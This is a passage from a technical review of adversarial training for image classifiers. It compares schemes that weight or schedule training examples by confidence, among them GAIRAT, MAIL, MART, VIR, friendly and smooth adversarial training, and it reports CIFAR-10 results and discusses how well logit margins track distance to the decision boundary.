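Here n is the batch size, x′ is the attacked input, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and w is the raw weight. The normalisation keeps the average weight at 1, so increasing one example's weight reduces the total weight of the others in its batch.

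GAIRAT is the scheme of Zhang and colleagues. It estimates an example's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction:

1. Start a counter κ at zero for each example.
2. Before each of the K attack steps, add 1 to κ if the network still classifies the current input correctly.
3. After the last step, turn κ into a raw weight.
4. Normalise the weights and update the network on the weighted loss.

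The third step uses this formula:

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives K = 10 and λ = −1. With these values, an example that the network misclassifies from the start has κ = 0 and a raw weight of 0.9997. The weight falls to 0.98 at κ = 2, 0.5 at κ = 4, 0.02 at κ = 6 and 0.000006 at κ = 10.

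Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found two faults in counting the steps an attack needs to change the prediction. First, the count depends on the path the attack takes. In one of their examples, ordinary PGD got stuck and failed to change the prediction in 50 steps, while a version with momentum and an adjustable step size changed it at the 15th. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable example as one of the safest. Second, the count is coarse, with only 11 possible values when K = 10. An example whose prediction changes only at the last step gets the same κ as one that resists the whole attack.

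Their own scheme, MAIL, replaces the count with the probability margin (PM), normally computed on the attacked input:

$$w = \text{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\text{PM} - \beta)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The raw weight is 0.5 when the margin equals β, higher when the margin is below β, and lower when it is above. A larger γ makes the change more abrupt. With the settings above, GAIRAT's formula equals sigmoid(−2(κ − 4)), which is the same curve in different notation. The important difference between the schemes is therefore whether they score examples by the margin or by κ.

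Both schemes begin with equal weights because early scores are unreliable. In their ResNet-18 experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the weights equal for the first 30 of 100 epochs, and Wang, Liu and colleagues did so for the first 74 epochs. Both groups introduced unequal weights when the learning rate first dropped.

### How close weighting comes to selection

Suppose a batch contains three examples with probability margins of 0.9, 0 and −0.5 on their attacked inputs. With γ = 10 and β = 0, MAIL gives them raw weights of about 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.993. These sum to 1.493, so multiplying each by 3/1.493 gives the normalised weights in the first row of the table. The other rows use the settings that Wang, Liu and colleagues chose for plain adversarial training and for TRADES.

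| MAIL settings | Margin 0.9 | Margin 0 | Margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 10, β = 0 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| γ = 10, β = −0.5 (plain adversarial training) | 0.000005 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| γ = 2, β = 0 (TRADES) | 0.31 | 1.09 | 1.60 |

With γ = 10 and β = 0, the confident example has about one four-thousandth of its usual influence, so it has almost no effect on training. Cross-entropy widens the gap further. With only two classes, the three margins correspond to true-class probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.25. Cross-entropy alone gives the least confident example a gradient fifteen times as large as the most confident one's, and the weighting raises that ratio to about 120,000.

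As γ grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function, so examples with margins below β share all the weight and those above it get none. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore describe their rule as a "softened" form of selection. But the rule saves no computation, because the program still attacks every example.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested MAIL with margins computed on the clean inputs. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 55.00% under PGD-100, compared with 55.25% when the margins were computed on the attacked inputs. Training could therefore probably skip the attack on examples whose clean margin gives them almost no weight. That would make MAIL a selection method, much like those that attack only part of each batch.

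The worked batch also shows a mismatch between MAIL's rule and the capacity argument. The argument is a reason to favour examples near the boundary, but MAIL's weight keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative. With β = −0.5, the example that the attack brings exactly to the boundary keeps only 4% of its usual influence, while the one well past it gets nearly three times the usual amount. Some examples with a margin of −0.5 under attack are correctly classified when clean, so they may well lie close to the boundary. But mislabelled and ambiguous pictures also have low margins, and MAIL gives them some of the highest weights. Zhang and colleagues recognised that discarding misclassified examples far from the boundary might work better, but they left outliers aside and gave all misclassified examples large weights.

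### Different treatments of misclassified examples

Weighting by entropy avoids this problem. *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2021) makes each attacked example's weight proportional to the entropy of the network's output. With two classes, true-class probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.25 give entropies of 0.20, 0.69 and 0.56 nats, or normalised weights of 0.41, 1.43 and 1.16. The example on the boundary now has the highest weight. Because entropy ignores the label, an example with a true-class probability of 0.05 has the same low weight as one at 0.95. In a later version, *Rethinking the Entropy of Instance in Adversarial Training* (2023), Kim and colleagues argued that giving more weight to misclassified or low-margin examples makes the network's internal representations of different classes overlap. This leaves more attacked examples with uncertain predictions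 that an attack can easily change.

The designers of MART drew the opposite conclusion about misclassified examples. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step attack. It misclassified 13% of the clean training pictures. They set these aside as one subset, chose an equally large subset of correctly classified pictures for comparison, and retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one subset at a time. They measured robustness with PGD-20:

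- **No attack**: leaving the misclassified pictures unattacked reduced robustness drastically, while leaving the correctly classified ones unattacked reduced it only slightly.
- **A single-step attack**: using this weaker attack on the misclassified pictures made almost no difference, but using it on the correctly classified ones tended to lower robustness.
- **An added penalty for unstable outputs**: this raised robustness for both subsets, and more so when they applied it to the misclassified pictures.

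The result for unattacked pictures seems to conflict with BulletTrain, which does not attack misclassified examples and still does well under PGD. The results probably differ because BulletTrain attacks an example again once the network classifies it correctly, whereas the subset in this experiment was never attacked. Both results fit the view that difficult examples need some attack, but not necessarily a strong one.

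MART builds the penalty into its loss:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked input and a penalty on the probability of the strongest wrong class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outputs on the clean and attacked inputs agree and grows as they differ more. TRADES applies the KL penalty equally to every example. MART multiplies it by one minus the true-class probability on the clean input, so for the same divergence it is 15 times as strong at a probability of 0.25 as at 0.95. The rest of the loss weights all examples equally, so even the most confident ones remain in training. Wang, Zou and colleagues reason that a network unable to classify a clean picture will struggle to classify the attacked version,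 but it can at least learn to give both the same output.

They also tested the parts of the loss separately with a ResNet-18. Robustness fell when they removed the confidence factor or the divergence, and it fell substantially when they replaced the extended cross-entropy with the ordinary one. MART's advantage over plain adversarial training is therefore only partly due to its treatment of low-confidence examples.

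### Combining confidence with the effect of the attack

Fakorede and colleagues have a different concern, that adversarial training works better for some classes than for others. In an experiment they cite, an ordinary network classified 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. After adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD was about 17% for cats and 59% for ships. Average accuracy over all classes hides this gap, and the gap is a reason to favour difficult examples even if capacity is not scarce.

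Their scheme, vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), multiplies two scores:

$$w = \alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)} \cdot \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \beta$$

The exponential is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean input, and the divergence measures how much the attack changes the output. An example therefore needs both low confidence and a large change to get a high weight, while β sets a minimum weight for all examples. With the paper's settings for plain adversarial training (α = 7, γ = 10, β = 0.007) and a divergence of 1, true-class probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.25 give weights of about 0.0075, 0.054 and 0.58. The highest weight is 77 times the lowest, but would be about 1,100 times the lowest without β, so the minimum helps greatly to keep confident examples in training.

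With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 51.58% under PGD-100. Weighting by the confidence score alone raised this to 54.50%, while weighting by the divergence alone gave 51.17%. The full rule reached 56.42%. The confidence score seems to account for much of the gain, but the divergence helps when combined with it. However, VIR does not normalise its weights to an average of 1, so introducing them at epoch 76 also changes the overall size of the updates. Some of the gain may come from that change rather than from the emphasis on particular examples.

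Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training (Ding, Sharma et al., 2020) sets each example's perturbation budget to its estimated distance from the decision boundary.

### The gains reported under PGD

The reported gains from these schemes under PGD are large. The table compares plain adversarial training with four of them on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets with 32 or 34 layers and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The figures for MART and GAIRAT were taken when each network was at its most robust during training.

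| Scheme | Attack | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, weighted | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | PGD-20 | 52.68% | 58.56% | −3.1 points |
| GAIRAT | PGD-20 | 51.96% | 57.81% | −1.2 points |
| MAIL | PGD-100 | 49.43% | 58.86% | −3.0 points |
| VIR | PGD-100 | 54.45% | 59.82% | +1.0 point |

The gains range from 5.4 to 9.4 points. For GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR, they are far larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was below 0.6 points in each case. MART also beat TRADES, which reached 56.40% under the same attack. The gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their size depends heavily on the baseline.

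GAIRAT's lead over plain adversarial training depends partly on when training stops. In the GAIRAT experiments, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 51.96% at its best point to 46.73% at the end, while GAIRAT's fell from 57.81% to 53.76%. GAIRAT therefore led by 7 points at the end of training, but saving the plain network at its best point would have cut that lead by more than 5 points. GAIRAT also lost 4 points to robust overfitting, not much less than the 5 lost by the plain method.

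The baselines also differ between studies. For a ResNet-18 under PGD-100, Wang, Liu and colleagues reported 48.91% accuracy with plain adversarial training, whereas Fakorede and colleagues reported 51.58% with a very similar training recipe. Both studies give 55.25% for MAIL, so its gain is 6.3 points in the first and 3.7 in the second. The identical MAIL figures suggest that Fakorede and colleagues took theirs from the earlier study.

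These results are also a rough test of the capacity argument. If weighting helps because capacity is scarce, it should help less in a larger network, but Wang, Liu and colleagues found that MAIL's gain under PGD-100 rose from 6.3 points with a ResNet-18 to 9.4 with a WideResNet. They took the larger network's higher accuracy as confirmation that capacity is limited. They may be right, since even the WideResNet could be too small, but the larger gain does not support the claim that weighting works because capacity is scarce.

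All the gains in the table are against PGD, the same kind of attack used to train the networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT does not protect equally well against every attack, and later tests with AutoAttack and rescaled logits gave considerably different results.

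## The case for starting with easy examples and sparing hard ones

Critics of concentrating on low-confidence examples doubt that the network can learn from them under a full-strength attack, especially early in training. When a ten-step attack starts from a picture that the network barely classifies correctly, the prediction may change after two steps. The other eight steps keep raising the loss, and the attacked picture can end up among clean pictures of another class. Training the network to give it the original label then lowers accuracy on clean pictures. These critics therefore want to strengthen the attack only as the network becomes able to resist it.

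Most methods that start with easy examples and spare hard ones use every picture throughout training and control how difficult the attack is allowed to make each one.

### Why a full-strength attack may come too early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this problem cross-over mixture. They illustrate it by training an eight-layer network on clean pictures of birds and deer from CIFAR-10 and plotting the outputs of its seventh layer. The two classes formed separate clusters. After a 20-step attack the clusters overlapped heavily, but they overlapped much less when each attack stopped as soon as the prediction changed. Because the network had seen only clean pictures, the plots show the start of adversarial training, when the network is most vulnerable. The overlap may shrink as the network becomes more robust.

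Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *SAT*, give a second reason, which concerns the gradients used to update the weights. They cite a bound by Liu and colleagues on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two sets of weights:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \ell_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

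The two constants limit how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the input. The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights get closer, but the second does not. Even a tiny update can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient can jump, and a larger budget ε allows larger jumps. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the bound is loose. It shows that such jumps are possible but not that they are common.

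Their best evidence comes from MNIST with a budget of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is extreme because a budget of 0.5 would let an attack turn every picture the same grey. Plain adversarial training produced a network that gave the same output for every input, so its accuracy was 11.22% with or without an attack. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate and the random seed did not help at any budget of 0.35 or more. When the attacks started weak and grew stronger, the same network reached a clean accuracy of 97.87% and a robust accuracy of 58.50% under AutoAttack. Unlike the similar collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw in small networks, this one cannot be due to a lack of capacity, because the network stayed the same size and only the schedule changed.

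### Raising the attack strength in stages

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, applied the idea of a curriculum to the number of attack steps. Their program works through a series of lessons:

1. Train on clean pictures.
2. After each epoch, measure accuracy on held-out pictures against every attack strength used so far.
3. When this accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, restore the best weights and add one step to the attack.
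4. Finish after the lesson with K steps.

K is 7 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and 10 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with a budget of 12/255. The schedule does not use the confidence of individual examples, and every picture in a lesson gets the same attack. Each step of a k-step attack has size ε/k, so even a one-step attack uses the whole budget. Later lessons search the permitted changes more finely but do not allow larger ones.

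Under this basic curriculum, a network could forget how to resist attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, a network that resisted almost all six-step attacks after lesson 7 resisted fewer than 10% of them after lesson 9. Cai and colleagues responded with batch mixing, which divides each batch equally among all the attack strengths used so far. They also added quantization, which rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image enters the network.

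The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of network. An input counted as robust only if the network still classified it correctly under PGD with various numbers of steps up to 100, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, and attacks generated on a substitute network.

| Training method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.18% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% | 41.40% |
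| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85% | 1.20% |
| Curriculum with quantization | 62.78% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum with both | 65.93% | 69.27% |

The curriculum alone lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. With batch mixing, the ResNet-50 learned to resist almost nothing except the attacks used in training. Its accuracy was 73.36% against those attacks, which had up to seven steps, but only 2.85% against the full set.

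The large gain therefore depends on quantization and is doubtful. A budget of 8/255 is about half the distance between two levels, so an attack can usually choose between only two levels for each pixel value. Cai and colleagues argue that this leaves stronger attacks few new adversarial inputs to find. But rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which hampers PGD even when adversarial inputs exist. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the method suffers from this effect, called gradient obfuscation. In a later comparison that Zhang, Xu and colleagues reproduce, curriculum adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.06% under PGD-20, against 45.80% for plain adversarial training, but a clean accuracy ten points lower, at 77.43%.

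### Stopping soon after the prediction changes

The friendly adversarial training of Zhang, Xu and colleagues adapts the attack to each example. Instead of the input with the highest loss, it looks for the least harmful input that still fools the network:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f(x'),y)-\min_k \ell(f(x'),k)\ge\rho$$

An input meets the condition if its loss for some wrong class is at least ρ lower than its loss for the correct class. If no permitted input does, the program uses the highest-loss input, as usual. The justification is that a successful attack lowers robust accuracy by the same amount whatever its margin. Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove that the clean loss plus the loss on the selected inputs is an upper bound on the robust error, and a tighter one than the worst inputs would give. However, the basic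 version of their method omits the clean loss, so it does not minimise this bound.

In practice, the program runs PGD, checks the prediction before each step, and stops τ steps after the first wrong prediction. Suppose a ten-step attack on one picture would give these probability margins:

| Attack steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.95 |

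The prediction changes at the second step, where the margin becomes negative. With τ = 0 the attack stops there, after two of the ten steps, and with τ = 2 it stops after four. Including the weight update, training on the picture takes three or five pairs of forward and backward passes instead of eleven.

A picture that the network misclassifies from the start gets only τ steps, while one that resists the attack gets all ten. This is almost the reverse of what BulletTrain does when it sorts the examples correctly, as the following step counts show.

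| Example | BulletTrain | Friendly, τ = 0 | Friendly, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified when clean | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction changes at step 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Prediction changes at step 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Prediction never changes | 0 to 2 | 10 | 10 |

The two methods overlap only in sparing misclassified examples, and they save computation at different times. As the network becomes more robust, BulletTrain can shorten more attacks, but friendly adversarial training must run more of them to the end. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the average number of backward passes per attack rose throughout training and jumped slightly when they lowered the learning rate.

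Saving attack steps does not automatically shorten training, because a graphics processor attacks a whole batch at once. Unless the program removes finished pictures from the batch, the batch takes as long as its slowest picture. Sitawarin and colleagues' algorithm also stops attacks early, but it only freezes the finished pictures instead of removing them. They reported that training was just slightly faster than plain adversarial training.

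For their main tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xu and colleagues used WideResNets with 32 or 34 layers and attacks of at most ten steps. With the plain loss, they trained for 120 epochs, starting with τ = 0 and raising it by one at epochs 50 and 90. They also combined early stopping with TRADES and MART. The C&W attack in the table is a version of PGD that maximises the largest wrong logit minus the true one. All tests limited perturbations to about 8/255, but some of the friendly networks were trained with twice that limit.

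| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
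| MART | 8/255 | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| Friendly MART | 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| Friendly MART | 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

At the usual training budget, stopping attacks early raised clean accuracy by about two to three points and changed robust accuracy under PGD-20 by less than one point. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports that stopping attacks early improves clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD-10 stays comparable. MART did less well under C&W, losing 1.4 points.

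Doubling the training budget increased robustness but removed most of the gain in clean accuracy. Friendly training's four-point gain under PGD-20 is over a weak version of plain adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that plain adversarial training, stopped at the right epoch, reached 56.8% under a PGD attack with the same budget, about the same as TRADES. That is eleven points above the weak version, a much larger difference than the gain from friendly training, though the training recipes may differ in other ways.

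At larger training budgets, results also differed between attacks. With a ResNet-18, plain adversarial training lost robustness sharply once the training budget exceeded about 0.06, or 15/255, while friendly training continued to improve under PGD. Above about 0.075, however, accuracy under C&W fell for both methods. Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain that the two attacks search in different directions, so training against one may not help against the other. They gave no AutoAttack results, which would be useful given this difference.

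### Stopping at a chosen confidence gap

Friendly adversarial training counts steps after the prediction changes. The method of Sitawarin and colleagues uses confidence directly. They called it progressive hardening in the title of an early version and later smooth adversarial training. Their main criterion is the softmax probability gap, which is the probability margin with its sign reversed. The attack looks for the highest loss it can reach while the gap stays within a limit λ:

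$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\ne y}p_j(x+\delta)-p_y(x+\delta)\le\lambda$$

The program approximates this by stopping PGD as soon as the gap exceeds λ, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. At λ = 0 the attack stops when it crosses the decision boundary, and at λ = 1 it never stops early, which makes the method identical to plain adversarial training. For the picture in the worked example, the attack takes two steps with λ = 0, three with λ = 1/3, five with λ = 2/3 and all ten with λ = 1.

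With two classes, the limit on the gap is the same as a limit on the loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\le -\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

The attack can therefore raise the loss only to about 0.69 when λ = 0, to 1.39 when λ = 0.5 and to 3.00 when λ = 0.9. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that stopping early solves the two-class problem exactly, provided PGD can find the inputs it needs, but with more classes it is a heuristic. The limit does not apply to clean images, so a confidently misclassified image can still have a high loss, though the attack does not raise it further.

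For the smaller of their two CIFAR networks, Sitawarin and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and raised λ by a third at epochs 40, 60 and 80. For the larger one, they found that raising λ earlier, at epochs 30, 40 and 50, worked better. They also used a schedule that raised λ steadily between epochs 30 and 70.

They tested with AutoAttack, which most early work on curricula did not do. They also kept each network from the epoch where it did best on validation data, so robust overfitting did not weaken the plain baseline. They trained a PreActResNet-20 (PRN) and a WideResNet-34-10 (WRN) on the CIFAR datasets, and a ResNet-34 on Imagenette, which has larger photographs in ten classes.

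| Dataset, network and budget | Clean, plain | Clean, smooth | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PRN, 8/255 | 80.67% | 83.99% | 45.19% | 44.54% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN, 8/255 | 86.18% | 86.84% | 49.72% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-100, PRN, 8/255 | 51.76% | 57.90% | 21.93% | 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN, 8/255 | 60.77% | 62.95% | 24.54% | 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10, PRN, 16/255 | 63.66% | 66.99% | 23.78% | 22.42% |
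| CIFAR-10, PRN, 24/255 | 41.68% | 52.58% | 15.21% | 12.24% |
| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.10% | 72.20% | 28.00% | 31.25% |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.55% | 62.15% | 21.05% | 20.00% |

Clean accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 23 points in one of them, and the gains tended to be largest where the attack made the task hardest. Robust accuracy rose in four, once by only 0.02 points, and fell in the other four. Sitawarin and colleagues did not report how much either accuracy varied between runs, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

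It is less clear whether the gain comes from a smoother loss, as Sitawarin and colleagues propose. They did measure less curvature near the final weights. But a smoother loss should also narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. On CIFAR-10, that gap was 2.33 ± 0.24 points with their method and 2.42 ± 0.18 with plain adversarial training, and these ranges largely overlap. A second version of the method, which limits curvature directly instead of the confidence gap, took about 50% more computing time and did worse in most settings.

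### The risk of attacking hard examples too little

The main objection is that a network may never learn to resist strong attacks on the examples where it is weakest. Ye and colleagues argue that Sitawarin and colleagues' method, by ending attacks early, can leave hard examples with too little adversarial training and so lower the robustness the network can reach. They did not include the method in their experiments.

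The objection applies more naturally to friendly adversarial training, which gives a misclassified picture at most τ steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this limit by training a small network and a ResNet-18 with every value of τ from 0 to 10, five times each. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose. Robust accuracy against C&W and against PGD with up to 100 steps rose at first but levelled off above τ = 2. One or two steps past the boundary seem to give nearly all the benefit, at least against these attacks. This fits the MART experiment, in which a single-step attack was enough for misclassified pictures.

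The attacks in smooth adversarial training do reach full strength before training ends, but its robust accuracy was still three points lower than that of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. One possible reason is that the attacks reached full strength too late. In the schedule for the smaller network, λ reached 1 at epoch 80, when the learning rate had fallen to a thousandth of its initial value and the weights could hardly change. The larger network had better results with a schedule that reached full strength earlier, which would fit this explanation, but Sitawarin and colleagues did not isolate the effect of timing.

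A method that never moves past the boundary did much worse. Customized adversarial training, by Cheng and colleagues, gives each example its own budget and raises it only while the network still classifies the attacked picture correctly. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was high, at 86.46% with the smaller network and 89.61% with the larger one. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 21.69% and 34.78%, compared with 45.19% and 49.72% for plain adversarial training. This looks like the cap that the objection predicts. But the method also uses label smoothing, which trains on less certain labels, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that this produced false robustness against PGD. Their test does not show how much of the lower AutoAttack accuracy came from training on weak attacks.

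### Confidence under noise and confidence on borrowed data

Researchers have also used confidence to spare difficult examples outside the standard setting. One such setting is randomized smoothing, which provides a guarantee instead of a test result. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and chooses the class that the underlying network predicts most often. If the network gives the correct class with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below this radius can change the answer:

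$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, an input with p = 0.99 has a certified radius of 1.16, while one with p = 0.6 has a radius of 0.13.

In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), Jeong and colleagues adjust the robustness target for each training example according to the network's confidence, measured as accuracy under noise. For low-confidence examples, the loss includes only the easiest noisy copies. Only high-confidence examples get an additional worst-case loss. They reason that training for a large certified radius around a difficult input can reduce accuracy on others. Like friendly adversarial training, the method sets the strictest targets for examples that the network already handles well. But a certified radius and accuracy under AutoAttack measure different things, so success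 here would not settle the dispute about PGD training.

Lee and Lee (2022), in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, use confidence to handle pictures from other datasets. Robust networks need more training data than ordinary ones, and their method, biased multi-domain adversarial training (BiaMAT), borrows pictures whose classes may not match those of the main task. Some of them contain visible patterns that are useful for the main task, while others would teach the network irrelevant ones. The program separates them as follows:

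1. Train adversarially on the main dataset alone for a few epochs.
2. Compute the average top probability on a batch from that dataset and multiply it by a constant π to get a threshold.
3. If the network's top probability on a borrowed picture is below the threshold, train on an attacked version with equal probability for every main class as its label.
4. Otherwise, train on an attacked version with the picture's own label, using a separate output layer.

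If the average top probability were 0.60 and π were 0.55, the threshold would be 0.33. A borrowed picture with a top probability of 0.5 would keep its label, while one at 0.2 would get the uniform label. Low-confidence pictures therefore stay in training, but the network learns only to be unsure about them, even under attack. This is meant to make the network rely less on patterns that an attack can easily alter.

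With ImageNet as the borrowed dataset, BiaMAT raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.53% to 50.78% with the plain loss and from 53.93% to 56.64% with TRADES. Clean accuracy rose by 1.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 24.13% to 27.65% with the plain loss. The improvement again looked larger under PGD-100, at 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 with the plain loss, three times the gain under AutoAttack. BiaMAT adds computation because each batch contained as many borrowed images as original ones.

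Most of the gain comes from the extra data. Lee and Lee also trained some networks with every borrowed picture given its own label, and others with every borrowed picture given the uniform label. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with the plain loss. The baseline without borrowed data scored 48.53%.

| Borrowed dataset | Own labels for all | Uniform labels for all | Confidence filter |
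|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.44% | 48.53% | 48.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48% | 49.89% | 50.08% |
| Places365 | 48.88% | 49.24% | 49.48% |
| ImageNet | 50.33% | 49.81% | 50.78% |

The filter beat the better of the two uniform treatments by less than half a point each time. Its practical advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance which treatment suits a dataset. Choosing the wrong one lost 0.6 to 1.6 points.

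Confidence mattered more when Lee and Lee tested an earlier method that assigns each borrowed picture to one of the main classes. Combined with TRADES and using all of ImageNet, this method reached 53.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below TRADES alone. Keeping only the 50,000 pictures that a classifier assigned most confidently to each CIFAR-10 class raised accuracy to 55.63%. The low-confidence pictures mostly had wrong labels, because ImageNet contains many things that belong to none of the ten classes. Hard examples in CIFAR-10 usually have correct labels, so removing them may not help as much.

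## Whether confidence measures distance to the decision boundary

Both approaches treat low confidence as a sign that an example lies near the decision boundary. BulletTrain uses it to find inputs that an attack can push across the boundary, and smooth adversarial training uses it to judge how far an attack has already gone. The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, and estimating it requires attacking every example, which is the computation that selection tries to avoid. Confidence takes little computation because it comes from the network's output, but distance is measured in the input space. How well the two correspond depends on how quickly the output changes with the input.

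### From a logit margin to a guaranteed distance

Kanai and colleagues limit this rate of change with Lipschitz constants. The constant L_k for class k is the most that its logit z_k can change per unit of change in the input:

$$|z_k(x_1)-z_k(x_2)|\le L_k\,\|x_1-x_2\|_\infty$$

An attack with budget ε can therefore lower the true class's logit by at most L_yε and raise a wrong class's logit by at most L_kε. For any permitted perturbation δ, this gives

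$$z_y(x+\delta)-z_k(x+\delta)\;\ge\; z_y(x)-z_k(x)-(L_y+L_k)\,\varepsilon$$

The attack fails if the right-hand side is positive for every wrong class. The clean gap to any wrong class is at least the logit margin m(x), so an example is safe whenever

$$m(x) > \big(L_y+\max_{k\ne y}L_k\big)\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose two examples both have a logit margin of 4 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the constants for the first example sum to 50, its margin can shrink by at most 1.6, so it is safe. If those for the second sum to 200, its margin could shrink by as much as 6.3, so it may not be safe. Dividing each margin by the sum of the constants gives guaranteed distances of 0.08 and 0.02, or about 20/255 and 5/255, so the guaranteed distances differ by a factor of four even though the model is equally confident on both examples.

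The inequality guarantees that an example with a wide margin is some distance from the boundary, but a narrow margin does not prove that the boundary is close, because the logits may change slowly around that example. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that a Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that margins rank examples by distance. If the constants sum to 100, examples at distances of 0.02 and 0.04 can have margins of up to 2 and 4. Margins of 1.8 and 0.5 are within those limits but rank the closer example as safer.

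Lipschitz constants are also hard to compute for deep networks. Kanai and colleagues instead used the size of each logit's gradient at the example, which can be smaller than the true constant. Even so, networks in which more test examples failed the resulting condition had lower accuracy under AutoAttack, so the margin and the local slope together are informative about robustness. But finding the largest gradient over ten classes takes about ten backward passes per example, as many as a ten-step attack, so selecting examples by this score requires substantial computation.

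Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derived a version that needs no constants. If a change to the input moves the logits by a vector Δ, the prediction can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of Δ. With a margin of 4, the logits must move by at least 2.83 to flip the prediction. But Δ is known only after running the network on the changed input, so the clean margin alone still doesn't give the slope.

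### The effect of logit scale

Rescaling the logits changes a network's confidence without moving its decision boundary. In a two-class network, for example, multiplying every logit by 10 raises a probability of 0.60 to about 0.98. The logit margin and the Lipschitz constants both grow tenfold, so the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary stays the same.

This is a problem for methods that compare confidence with a fixed threshold. With two classes and λ = 1/3, smooth adversarial training stops an attack once the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's by 0.69. After the tenfold rescaling, the attack stops where that gap in the original network is only 0.069, which is much closer to the boundary. The stopping point is the same at every scale only when λ = 0.

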